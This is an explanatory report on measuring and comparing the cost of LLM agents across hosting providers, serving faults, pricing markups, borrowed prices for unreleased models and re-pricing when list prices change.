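Comparing the calculated cost with the bill can reveal mistakes. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* did this for 2,848 runs on three Claude models. The median difference for each model was under 1% with the five-minute cache-write price and 23% to 33% with the one-hour price, so the runs had evidently used five-minute writes.

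*Harness or Model?* calculated a cost of $242 for one scaffold, but Anthropic's software reported $295. Cache writes would explain the difference only if they cost about $14 per million tokens, but even one-hour writes on that model cost $10, so some usage was probably missing from the log. At $295, the scaffold's cost advantage over its rival shrinks from $164 to $111.

When usage data are missing or inconsistent, *IBIB* withholds the cost results. *Frontier3DBench* publishes costs from incomplete logs but labels them as lower bounds. If an agent's lower bound is already higher than the full cost of a more accurate rival, the agent can't be on the Pareto frontier, because counting the missing tokens would only raise its cost.

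## Choosing a hosting service for an open-weight model

Any company can serve an open-weight model through its own API and set its own price, so an evaluator testing an agent built on such a model has to choose a host. This choice can change the cost more than most price cuts do. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by November 2026 fifteen hosts offered it. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, an average task cost $0.07 on the cheapest host and $0.76 on the most expensive, a 10.5-fold range.

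An open-weight model's accuracy also differs between hosts, although they all start from the same published weights. A cost-adjusted score therefore describes the model on one host, and the accuracy and cost figures must both come from that host.

### How serving changes a model

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and a host can save money by storing them less precisely, which is called quantization. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer chips and each chip spends less time reading from memory. But quantization also rounds the weights, which introduces error. Suppose the weights range from −0.8 to 0.8 and the host can store only evenly spaced values. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and a weight of 0.34 becomes about 0.338. With 4 bits there are only 16, about 0.1 apart, and the same weight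 becomes roughly 0.3. Real formats reduce the error by fitting a separate scale to each small block of weights.

Whether 4 bits per weight is too few depends on the model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* describes reference copies that the company runs with each developer's recommended settings. The gpt-oss-120b copy stores most weights in a 4-bit format, because OpenAI published them that way, while the copy of Z AI's GLM-5.2 uses 8 bits. A host that serves both models at 4 bits therefore matches the reference precision for gpt-oss-120b but halves it for GLM-5.2.

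Serving a model at 4-bit precision may reduce its accuracy only slightly. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) lists three hosts that label their GLM-5.2 service as 4-bit. Nebius matched the reference copy's accuracy, Parasail reached 98% of it and DeepInfra 73%. DeepInfra's low score must have some cause besides the number of bits. DeepInfra was the cheapest of 17 hosts, at an average of $0.37 per million tokens, while CoreWeave charged $0.49 and reached 97% of the reference accuracy.

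Output limits are another common cause, because they can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its comparison of hosts in August, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on difficult science questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and that several hosts had lower limits. Other hosts cut answers off before reaching the limit they advertised.

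Some hosts also fail to apply the buyer's settings. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced scores for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 problems, with 32 runs on each host at high reasoning effort. Six hosts had a median of 93.3%, while Microsoft Azure had 80.0%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure was using an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Epoch AI later found that Amazon Bedrock performed the same at all three effort levels because the setting wasn't reaching it correctly through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.

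These faults affect cost as well as accuracy. Artificial Analysis found that hosts with low scores generally produced fewer output tokens, and that the worst produced about half as many as the reference. Such a host can cost less per task at the same token price simply because the model stops reasoning too early.

### Faults that affect agents more than single answers

Running an agent depends on parts of the serving software that answering a single question barely uses. A language model takes one continuous text as input, so the host has to combine the instructions, tool descriptions, earlier replies and tool results, with markers between them, according to rules called the chat template. The host also has to find any tool calls in the model's output and convert them into a form that the scaffold can execute.

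vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly this can go wrong with the correct weights. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own API had produced about 1,300 valid tool calls, and the engineer's copy produced 218. There were three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
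- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The parser discarded otherwise usable tool calls if their identifiers had a slightly wrong format.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that were not available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with software that restricts what the model can write. vLLM did not include that software, so people who downloaded the weights and ran them in vLLM did not get the same protection.

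Moonshot AI tests other companies' services in the same way. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives November 2025 results for two versions of the model, again with 4,000 requests to each host. The table shows the share of tool calls that matched the required format on hosts listed for both versions.

| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
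| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

DeepInfra was perfect on one version and well below perfect on the other, and the reverse was true of AtlasCloud. An evaluator can't assume a host with good results for one model will serve the next one correctly. Epoch AI similarly found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

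A correctly formatted call can still come at the wrong moment. Moonshot also checks whether a host's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. It calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + host only + official only)

Moonshot tests companies that host its K2 model by comparing their tool calls with those of its official API on the same requests. The F1 score is higher when both services call a tool on the same requests, and lower when only one does. With K2 0905, every call from Groq had the right format, but its F1 score was only 69.5%. Moonshot accepts anything above 80%, because the model's output is random and the official API averages 84% when compared with itself. Moonshot competes with the companies it tests, but they can check its results on the half of the test requests it has published.

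Small failure rates add up over a long run. Suppose 15% of an agent's tool calls are invalid and the agent repeats each one until it works. Forty successful calls then take about 47 attempts. If a rejected call adds as much text as a successful one, the forty-call bug-fixing run would use 7.0 million input tokens instead of 5.1 million. A multiple-choice benchmark would not reveal this fault. The 15% is only an illustration, since Moonshot's requests may be harder to format correctly than an ordinary agent's.

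Context limits also matter more for agents because the history grows with every call. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists a limit of 205,000 tokens on Databricks and 1 million on the other ten hosts. The bug-fixing agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 6,000 per call, so it would exceed the Databricks limit on its 34th call. On any of the other hosts, it could continue for more than 160 calls.

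The API format a scaffold uses to call the host can also affect scores. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax, another developer of open-weight models, reported a 23-point difference between its own API format and the widely used OpenAI-compatible format on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents.

### Price and accuracy across hosts

The Artificial Analysis accuracy index compares each host with the reference copy on three tests: 500 tool-use tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. It repeats the tool-use tasks three times and the others ten times, expresses each score as a percentage of the reference, and averages the three. These are some of the November 2026 results for gpt-oss-120b:

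| Host | Cost per task | Accuracy relative to reference | Failed requests | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 100% | 11.9% | 11.0 |
| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 98% | 31.6% | 86.0 |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 100% | 0.0% | 4.9 |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 78% | 0.0% | 6.3 |
| Together AI | $0.35 | 81% | 7.3% | 16.6 |
| Amazon Bedrock | $0.35 | 104% | 3.4% | 11.2 |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 92% | 0.7% | 0.9 |

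More expensive hosts were not reliably more accurate. Together AI cost nearly three times as much per task as Crusoe and was much less accurate. Cerebras charged the most and was the fastest, and its speed may be worth the price if a person is waiting for the agent. Hosts also differ in their cache discounts and in how often they find text in the cache, so their price ranking may change for an agent that re-sends a long history.

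The cheapest hosts had high rates of failed requests, including rate limits and timeouts. If failures are independent and a scaffold tries each call up to three times, an agent making forty calls would have at least one call fail all three tries in 72% of runs at DeepInfra's failure rate, 7% at CoreWeave's and none at Crusoe's. In practice, failures tend to cluster when a host is busy, so waiting longer between tries would help, but it would also add time to runs on hosts that are already slow.

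Artificial Analysis measures cost on the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a separate group of benchmarks, so dividing the cost column by the accuracy column does not give a cost per solved task. The accuracy column can also hide poor tool use, which matters to agents. In August, some gpt-oss-120b hosts solved 22% of the tool-use tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. A host with that result and perfect scores on the other two tests would have an overall accuracy of about 86%, even though it solved two fifths fewer tool-use tasks than the reference.

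For some models, accuracy differs little between hosts. In August, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference. In November, the eleven hosts of Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 101% of the reference score. In an earlier Artificial Analysis comparison, token prices varied 2.7-fold across Kimi K3 hosts. An evaluator who runs an agent on Kimi K3 can worry less about accuracy but still has to state which host's price the cost figure uses.

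### Testing which model an API serves

Benchmark scores can miss small changes to a model, and an evaluator may also want to check whether a host serves the model it lists. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The evaluator sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, the evaluator can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and measure the difference between the groups. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, the host and the trusted copy probably have different output distributions. The project also released a million model outputs, some from quantized or watermarked versions, for developing better tests.

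*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It combined the test with LLMmap, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its replies. The two methods broadly agreed across eight model configurations from three services. On one service, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions.

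*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing the test doesn't certify a host, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A host could pass on short science questions and still mishandle tool calls. A small sample can also miss a real difference. If the trusted copy gives a particular answer 70% of the time and the host gives it 60% of the time, an evaluator who compares only that answer needs about 360 replies from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

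A failed test is also hard to interpret. A different sampling default or output limit changes the output distribution even if the weights are the same, and the changed outputs may be no less accurate. The test is most useful as a warning that the evaluator should examine the host more closely or run the benchmark there separately.

A benchmark score from a hosted model may not last. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replaced a model's weights behind the same API address without notice, and that OpenRouter could, by default, serve different quantizations of a model under one name. An agent's first call could then go to an 8-bit copy and its second to a 4-bit copy at another company, and the switch would probably also lose the cache discount. The average score from such runs reflects a mix of hosts that may change the next day.

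### Combining one host's accuracy with another's price

Suppose the same agent is run on two hosts of one model. Host X solves 60% of tasks at $0.50 per task, and host Y solves 48% at $0.30. A leaderboard that combines the best published accuracy with the lowest published price would list the model at 60% for $0.30 per task, a result neither host achieved.

| Entry | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
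|---|---|---|---|
| Host X | 60% | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| Host Y | 48% | $0.30 | $0.63 |
| X's accuracy with Y's cost | 60% | $0.30 | $0.50 |

The agent in the last row has X's accuracy and Y's price, but nobody can buy it. Including it would remove X and Y from the Pareto frontier, and could also remove a real competitor. For example, an agent on another model that solves 55% at $0.40 belongs on the frontier because it is cheaper than X and more accurate than Y, but it is less accurate and more expensive than the imaginary agent.

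The error can be less obvious if the evaluator combines X's token counts with Y's prices. Suppose Y charges 20% less per token and also uses 25% fewer tokens because it cuts the model's reasoning short. Its cost then falls from $0.50 to $0.30. X's tokens at Y's prices would cost $0.40, so the leaderboard would show a score of 60% at $0.40. That is closer to the truth, but a buyer who chose Y would get 48% at $0.30.

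With the real figures, Y costs less per solved task even though it solves fewer tasks. Whether a buyer should choose it depends on how much a solved task is worth to them. On 100 tasks, X costs $20 more and solves 12 more, so each additional solution costs $1.67. A company that would otherwise pay an engineer to finish the work would probably choose X.

When a leaderboard lists only one price for an open-weight model, buyers can mistakenly combine one host's price with another host's benchmark results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's entry *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* lists $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. To use its cost figures, a buyer also needs to know which host charged that price and whether the same host produced the answers.

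### Running a comparison, and when the developer's API is enough

An evaluator can avoid these problems with the following procedure:

1. Choose a host and a precision, and record both. When using a router, restrict it to that host. Moonshot's instructions for OpenRouter do this with a setting that allows only one named provider.
2. Before the full benchmark, run a few tasks to check the context and output limits, the reasoning effort setting and the format of tool calls.
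3. Take the accuracy, the token counts and the cost from the same runs.
4. Decide how to count failed requests. Epoch AI scored them as wrong answers when it compared hosts, but for its regular benchmark results it normally reruns them until none remain. A buyer will experience the failures, whereas a researcher studying the model wants to exclude them.
5. Repeat the runs, both to reduce noise and to catch changes in the service, and give the date of each result.
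6. Report each host as a separate point on the chart of accuracy against cost.

Repeating the tests matters because hosts fix faults quickly and sometimes introduce new ones. Within five days of Willison's first report, Azure had risen from 80.0% to 93.3% on the AIME problems and Groq from 86.7% to 93.3%, while Amazon had fallen from 83.3% to 80.0%. Noise matters just as much, because if hosts X and Y each attempted 100 tasks once, their 12-point gap would be 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance.

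Five runs of 100 tasks would cost $250 on X, and adding Y would raise the total to $400. Repeating both every quarter would cost $1,600 a year for one agent on one model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* estimates that its full set of checks for a single deployment takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours.

Using only the developer's own API is simpler. The developer knows how to run the model, and the result shows what the model can do when the serving software works. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* takes a model's price and speed from a "representative endpoint", usually the developer's own API. This is a sound choice if the accuracy score comes from the same endpoint. The developer's API may also be the cheapest. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, DeepSeek's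 own API cost $1.77 per task, less than the API of any of the other seven hosts.

But the developer does not always host the model, and its API is not always the most reliable. OpenAI is not among the 15 hosts of gpt-oss-120b, so an evaluator who wants a reference has to run the weights on rented or owned hardware. In the November comparison of Kimi K3 hosts, Moonshot's own API had the highest rate of failed requests (8.8%) and the longest wait for an answer to begin.

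Evaluators with private test questions have another reason to avoid a developer's own API, which Epoch AI notes often has weaker data security than other hosts. *How far behind are open models* points out that evaluators who use other hosts to protect private tests may be measuring degraded copies, which could exaggerate the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

A study of what a model can do usually needs only one carefully checked host, and the developer's API is a reasonable default. A comparison for buyers should also include the cheapest host that passes the initial checks, because many buyers will consider it. Testing more hosts is worth the expense mainly when the agent is so close to a rival in accuracy or cost that a different host could change which one a buyer should choose.

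## Judging whether a price reflects the cost of serving the model

An average task on gpt-oss-120b costs about ten times as much on the most expensive host as on the cheapest, although both start from the same weights. Part of that gap comes from what each host spends on chips, electricity and staff, and part from how much it charges on top. Any token price combines the two:

price = cost to serve × markup

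A provider with a markup of 1 breaks even on its tokens, and one with a markup below 1 sells them at a loss. Cost-adjusted scores use prices, so they depend on each provider's markup as well as on the resources each agent used.

### How unequal markups reverse a ranking

Suppose agents F and G run on models from different companies. F solves more tasks and also costs less to serve.

| | Agent F | Agent G |
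|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 70% | 60% |
| Cost to serve per task | $0.35 | $0.42 |
| Cost to serve per solved task | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Price per solved task if both markups are 3 | $1.50 | $2.10 |
| Price per solved task if F's markup is 4 and G's is 1.5 | $2.00 | $1.05 |

F stays ahead of G when both have the same markup. G overtakes F once F's markup is more than 1.4 times G's, because G costs 1.4 times as much to serve per solved task. With the markups in the last row, G also joins the Pareto frontier, although it uses more resources than F and solves fewer tasks.

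### Why markups differ

Providers can charge more when buyers have few alternatives. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes the high price of reasoning models to this market power. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 entered the market in early 2025 at $0.55, 96% less. Du reasons that no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive.

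R1's price is good evidence that a reasoning model can be cheap to serve, provided DeepSeek was not selling at a loss. It is weaker evidence about o1's markup, because o1 may have been a much larger model that cost more to run.

Competition has increased since then. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. More competition normally lowers markups, but a shortage of chips can keep them high. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic has consistently had more demand than its computing capacity could meet.

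Launch discounts temporarily lower the markup. Mistral Large 4, from October 2026, had list prices of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, but Mistral charged about half of that at launch. A run with a million fresh input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $1.78 at the list price and about $0.89 at the launch price. A rival that was equally accurate and cost $1.20 for the same run would rank below it during the discount and above it afterwards. Evaluators who use a launch price should check it again on the day they publish and give the list price next to it.

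Markups also differ between buyers, as with the $1 deals for US federal agencies, and between models from one company. In October 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Buyers can't tell from the price whether Terra costs half as much to serve or has a lower markup.

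A company may sell below cost to win users, but a price cut alone is not evidence of that. The Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) lists lower prices among the reasons OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter. A seller with a large markup can cut its price, attract more use and still make a profit on each token.

### Losses on tokens, on subscriptions and on the whole company

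People who call AI prices subsidised may mean that a provider loses money on its API tokens, on its subscriptions, or as a company. Benchmarks mostly use API prices, so only a loss on API tokens would make their cost figures lower than the cost of serving the model.

A company's overall loss does not by itself show that its prices are below the cost of serving its models, because the company also spends money on research, training and staff. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, PYMNTS reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which puts total operating costs at about $20.9 billion. OpenAI would have lost money on serving its paying customers that quarter only if serving them had cost more than $10 billion, or 48%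 of its operating costs. At Anthropic, serving customers made up about 14% of operating costs in the first half of 2026.

Net losses can reflect the cost of tokens even less closely. Anthropic's net loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, almost $5 for every dollar of revenue. But according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, mainly because the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more to investors. The operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the period at positive $3.9 billion.

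### What providers earn on the tokens they sell

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026, when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares. The table uses figures that Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the filing. The markup is revenue divided by the cost of serving customers.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
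| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Average markup | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Share of revenue kept once serving is paid for | 12% | 85% |
| Share kept once marketing and partners' fees are also paid | 2% | 66% |
| All computing, including training and research | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its computing costs between serving, training and research, so it may have assigned too little to serving. But even if all of its computing in the first half of 2026 had gone to serving customers, 45% of its revenue would have been left after paying for it.

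The 85% figure probably overstates what Anthropic keeps from each sale. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and records the reseller's cut under sales and marketing. The 66% figure is what remains after subtracting those fees, but also advertising and other marketing, so the most useful figure is between the two. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, which makes the two companies' margins hard to compare.

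These are also averages over API tokens and subscriptions. Anthropic spent at most $2.38 billion, or 15% of revenue, on serving all its customers, so API tokens were profitable as a group if they brought in more than that. They very likely did, since much of the company's growth came from businesses and many customers pay by the token. Hindustan Times reports that about 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year each. Individual models could still have been sold at a loss.

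In mid-2025, however, Anthropic may well have been subsidising some of its prices. It kept an average of only 12% of its 2025 revenue after serving costs, so a good margin on one product would have meant a loss on another. For example, if API sales had made up 80% of revenue and kept 30% after serving costs, Anthropic would have spent $1.60 serving subscribers for every dollar they paid.

DeepSeek published more detailed figures in March 2025, covering one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. It used an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $87,072 for the day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. If DeepSeek had charged R1's list price for every token, it would have earned $562,027, about 6.5 times the rental cost.

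DeepSeek called that revenue theoretical because V3 was cheaper than R1, its app and website were free, and it gave discounts at night. Its actual income was much lower, but free use doesn't affect the margin on paid tokens. Even at the 75% night discount on R1, the same calculation leaves 38% of revenue after the cost of the chips. The calculation excludes staff and research costs and assumes that tokens cost the same to serve day and night.

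Outsiders can make similar estimates of serving cost when they know how fast a server runs a model. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens per second for a server with eight chips. If the server costs $16 an hour, that is $0.30 per million output tokens, while R1's price was $2.19. At half that speed, the estimate would double. For proprietary models, outsiders usually have to guess both the speed and the model's size, so their estimates can easily be several times too high or too low.

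These figures are good evidence that DeepSeek in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 charged well above the cost of serving an average API token. They don't show whether OpenAI or Google did the same, or whether any particular model is priced well above its serving cost. But they suggest that high markups now distort comparisons of leading models at least as much as subsidies do.

### Flat-rate plans and metered billing

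The case that subscriptions are subsidised is stronger, because a flat fee doesn't rise with use. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it more than he had expected. Anthropic announced weekly limits that July and said that one subscriber on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models.

API prices include a markup, so a subscriber on a $200 plan can use more than $200 of tokens at those prices before the company loses money. At Anthropic's average markup, the break-even point would be about $230 of tokens in the first half of 2025 and about $1,370 in the first half of 2026. These figures are rough because the markup on API tokens alone may differ from the average.

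Most subscribers probably stay below that limit. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites Anthropic data that put typical use of its coding agent at $150 to $250 per developer per month. At the 2026 markup, that usage would cost Anthropic about $22 to $37 to serve. He also cites a 2026 Gartner forecast, in which about 6% of technology leaders reported spending over $2,000 per developer per month on coding tokens. That usage would cost Anthropic more than $290 to serve, so a developer at that level would be unprofitable on a $200 plan.

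Gartner expects metered billing to displace subscriptions as agents work more independently. If a provider ended its flat plan, a developer who uses $2,000 of tokens a month at API prices could see the bill rise tenfold. Neither the agent's benchmark cost at API prices nor the provider's cost of serving the model would change. A company that runs agents on flat-rate plans should therefore compare them at both its current fee and the API price.

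### Competing hosts as a check on the cost to serve

The price of an open-weight model gives some indication of what it costs to serve. A host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model. If it charges far more than its costs, another company can serve the same model for less. When several hosts keep charging similar low prices for months, the cost to serve is probably no higher than those prices.

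This check can mislead even when hosts run the model properly. A host may sell at a loss to attract customers, fill idle chips, or charge extra for speed. The developer may also be able to serve the model more cheaply than anyone else. DeepSeek's own API, for example, was the cheapest way to run DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A host may also use different markups for different types of token. Zeng and colleagues list prices from OpenRouter on 12 October 2026, including these from a host called Wafer, in dollars per million tokens:

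| Model | Fresh input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.035 | $0.034 | $1.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | $0.13 | $0.12 | $0.23 |

Both models charge nearly as much for cache reads as for fresh input, although reusing stored text saves the host most of the processing. The cache-read and fresh-input prices therefore can't both be close to the cost of serving. Which model is cheaper also depends on the use. An agent run with a million cached tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 5.0 cents on V4.1 Flash and 12.2 cents on V4 Flash. A single answer with 2,000 fresh input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 1.6 cents on V4.1 Flash and 0.3 cents on V4 Flash.

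Host prices are even less informative about proprietary models. Du scores 318 models on quality per dollar and attributes the low scores of OpenAI and Anthropic to their pricing strategies rather than inferior technology. Prices alone can't show whether those low scores come from high markups or high running costs.

### Prices for models that nobody sells

Researchers who train their own model often have no price for it, so they use another model's price. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mint-Agent* for two finance models, Mint-Cu and Mint-Ag, which they trained from the open-weight models Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B. They ran the new models themselves and multiplied the token counts by the Qwen models' prices. On the second version of FinanceAgentBench, a benchmark of financial research tasks, Mint-Ag scored 60.5% at $0.213 per task, compared with 56.8% at $0.959 for GPT-5.6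 Sol.

Further training doesn't change a model's size, so each token should need about the same amount of computation. A company selling Mint-Ag might still charge more than the Qwen price, to recover the cost of training or because a specialised model with few users leaves chips idle. Mint-Ag would still be cheaper than Sol on this benchmark at up to 4.5 times the Qwen price, so the claim of lower cost is fairly robust. The accuracy lead is less secure because it amounts to one task out of 27, averaged over three runs.

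Zeng and colleagues borrowed prices by size for their three WorkPilot models. They compared cost with ratings on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work.

| Model | Rating (Elo) | Borrowed price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkPilot-4B | 1375 | A quarter of Nex-N2.5-mini's | $0.012 |
| WorkPilot-35B-A3B | 1565 | Nex-N2.5-mini's | $0.031 |
| WorkPilot-27B | 1612 | Qwen3.8-27B's | $0.396 |

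The paper places all three models on the Pareto frontier, but WorkPilot-4B's place depends on pricing it at one quarter of Nex-N2.5-mini's price. At the full price, WorkPilot-4B would cost about 4.8 cents per task. It would drop off the frontier because it would be more expensive and perform worse than WorkPilot-35B-A3B. The same would happen at any price above about 65% of Nex-N2.5-mini's.

The models' sizes make it hard to justify pricing WorkPilot-4B at a quarter of WorkPilot-35B-A3B's price. The smaller model has about a ninth as many parameters, so it needs much less memory. But the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the smaller one does at least as much arithmetic per token.

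The cost gap between the two larger models also depends on which companies' prices the team borrowed. WorkPilot-27B costs 13 times as much per task as WorkPilot-35B-A3B, partly because its borrowed output price is 23 times as high. Some of that price difference may reflect the cost of serving the model, since WorkPilot-27B uses about nine times as many parameters per token, but the prices also come from two different sellers, whose markups may differ.

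Zeng and colleagues call their figures standardized estimates rather than invoices. They assume that every model read 99.2% of its input from the cache, and they leave out cache writes. Their method works best for models that share a price, such as WorkPilot-35B-A3B and the Qwen model it came from, because any difference in cost then comes from the number of tokens.

The ARC Prize Foundation had less information in December 2024, when it tested o3-preview, an unreleased OpenAI model. It first used o1's price to estimate a cost of about $20 per task for the cheaper of two settings. In 2025, it decided that o1-pro was a closer match and raised the estimate to about $200. o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1, so the switch to its price explains the entire increase. OpenAI later released o3 at two thirds of o1's price, which would have given an estimate of about $13, but the released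 o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested.

The runs used about 330,000 tokens per task whichever price applied. An estimate like this can support the claim that o3-preview needed a lot of text to solve a puzzle, but not a precise comparison with commercially available models. Researchers who borrow a price should name its source and calculate how much higher the price could be before their conclusion changes (a factor of 4.5 for Mint-Ag).

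### When a subsidy makes a price misleading

A subsidized price isn't misleading for someone buying today. If a provider sells tokens for half what they cost to serve, the buyer pays the lower price, so an agent that is cheaper because of the subsidy is still cheaper to use.

The objection is stronger for a long contract, unless the contract fixes the price. A half-price launch offer that lasts one month lowers the average price over a year by only 4%. A company's overall losses also matter, even when it sells tokens at a profit. A company that loses over $10 billion a quarter has to raise more money, cut spending or earn more from its customers, possibly by charging higher prices.

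Prices could also fall. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. If demand grew more slowly than that capacity, Anthropic might cut prices so that more of it is used. Buyers should therefore check whether a long commitment would still make sense if prices rose or fell.

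The objection also applies to claims about efficiency. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. If its markup on Opus stayed the same, the cost of serving a task also fell by about 40%. But a company could offer buyers the same saving by accepting a smaller markup, without making its model more efficient.

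## Keeping results comparable when prices change

A published cost per task goes out of date when the provider changes its prices, but an evaluator who has kept the token counts can recalculate it from another price list. This is called re-pricing, and it works for most results, except when prices influenced what the agent did during the run.

### How fast prices move

Providers leave most list prices unchanged but occasionally make a very large change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that 72% of the 203 models with a price in both July and August 2026 had the same lowest price in both months. But OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens, and cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by the same percentage in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut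 or froze prices within six weeks that summer. Prices also rise, usually when a launch discount ends, as with Gemini 4 Carbon. A cost figure can therefore stay accurate for a year, or an 80% price cut can make it five times too high overnight.

The going price for a type of model can move even faster, because new models arrive at new prices. Du compares the input prices of reasoning models with those of other models in each quarter:

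| Quarter | Reasoning, per million tokens | Other models, per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
| October to December 2024 | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| January to March 2025 | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| April to June 2025 | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

The premium disappeared when DeepSeek's R1 entered the market and came back when OpenAI released o3. Neither shift required an existing model's price to change. The last row also depends on its date, since o3's price after the June cut was only 4.7 times that of the other models. Someone updating the cost of an agent that ran on o1 needed o1's own price history, because the trend for reasoning models would have given a badly wrong figure.

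### Separating price from usage

A new model can cost less per task because its tokens are cheaper, because it uses fewer of them, or both:

new cost ÷ old cost = price ratio × usage ratio

Claude Opus 5.5 has input and output prices 20% below those of Opus 5, but Anthropic reports a saving of about 40% per task. If every token price had fallen by 20%, the usage ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so Opus 5.5 would use about 25% fewer tokens of each type. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* cites Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 also matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

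Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. With the same tokens, the forty-call bug-fixing run costs $5.04 at Opus 5 prices and $3.07 at Opus 5.5 prices, a fall of 39%. For the four-call run, the fall is 23%. If Anthropic's 40% figure comes from long runs with heavy caching, lower prices could account for almost all of the saving. Working out how much usage fell would require token counts by type for both models.

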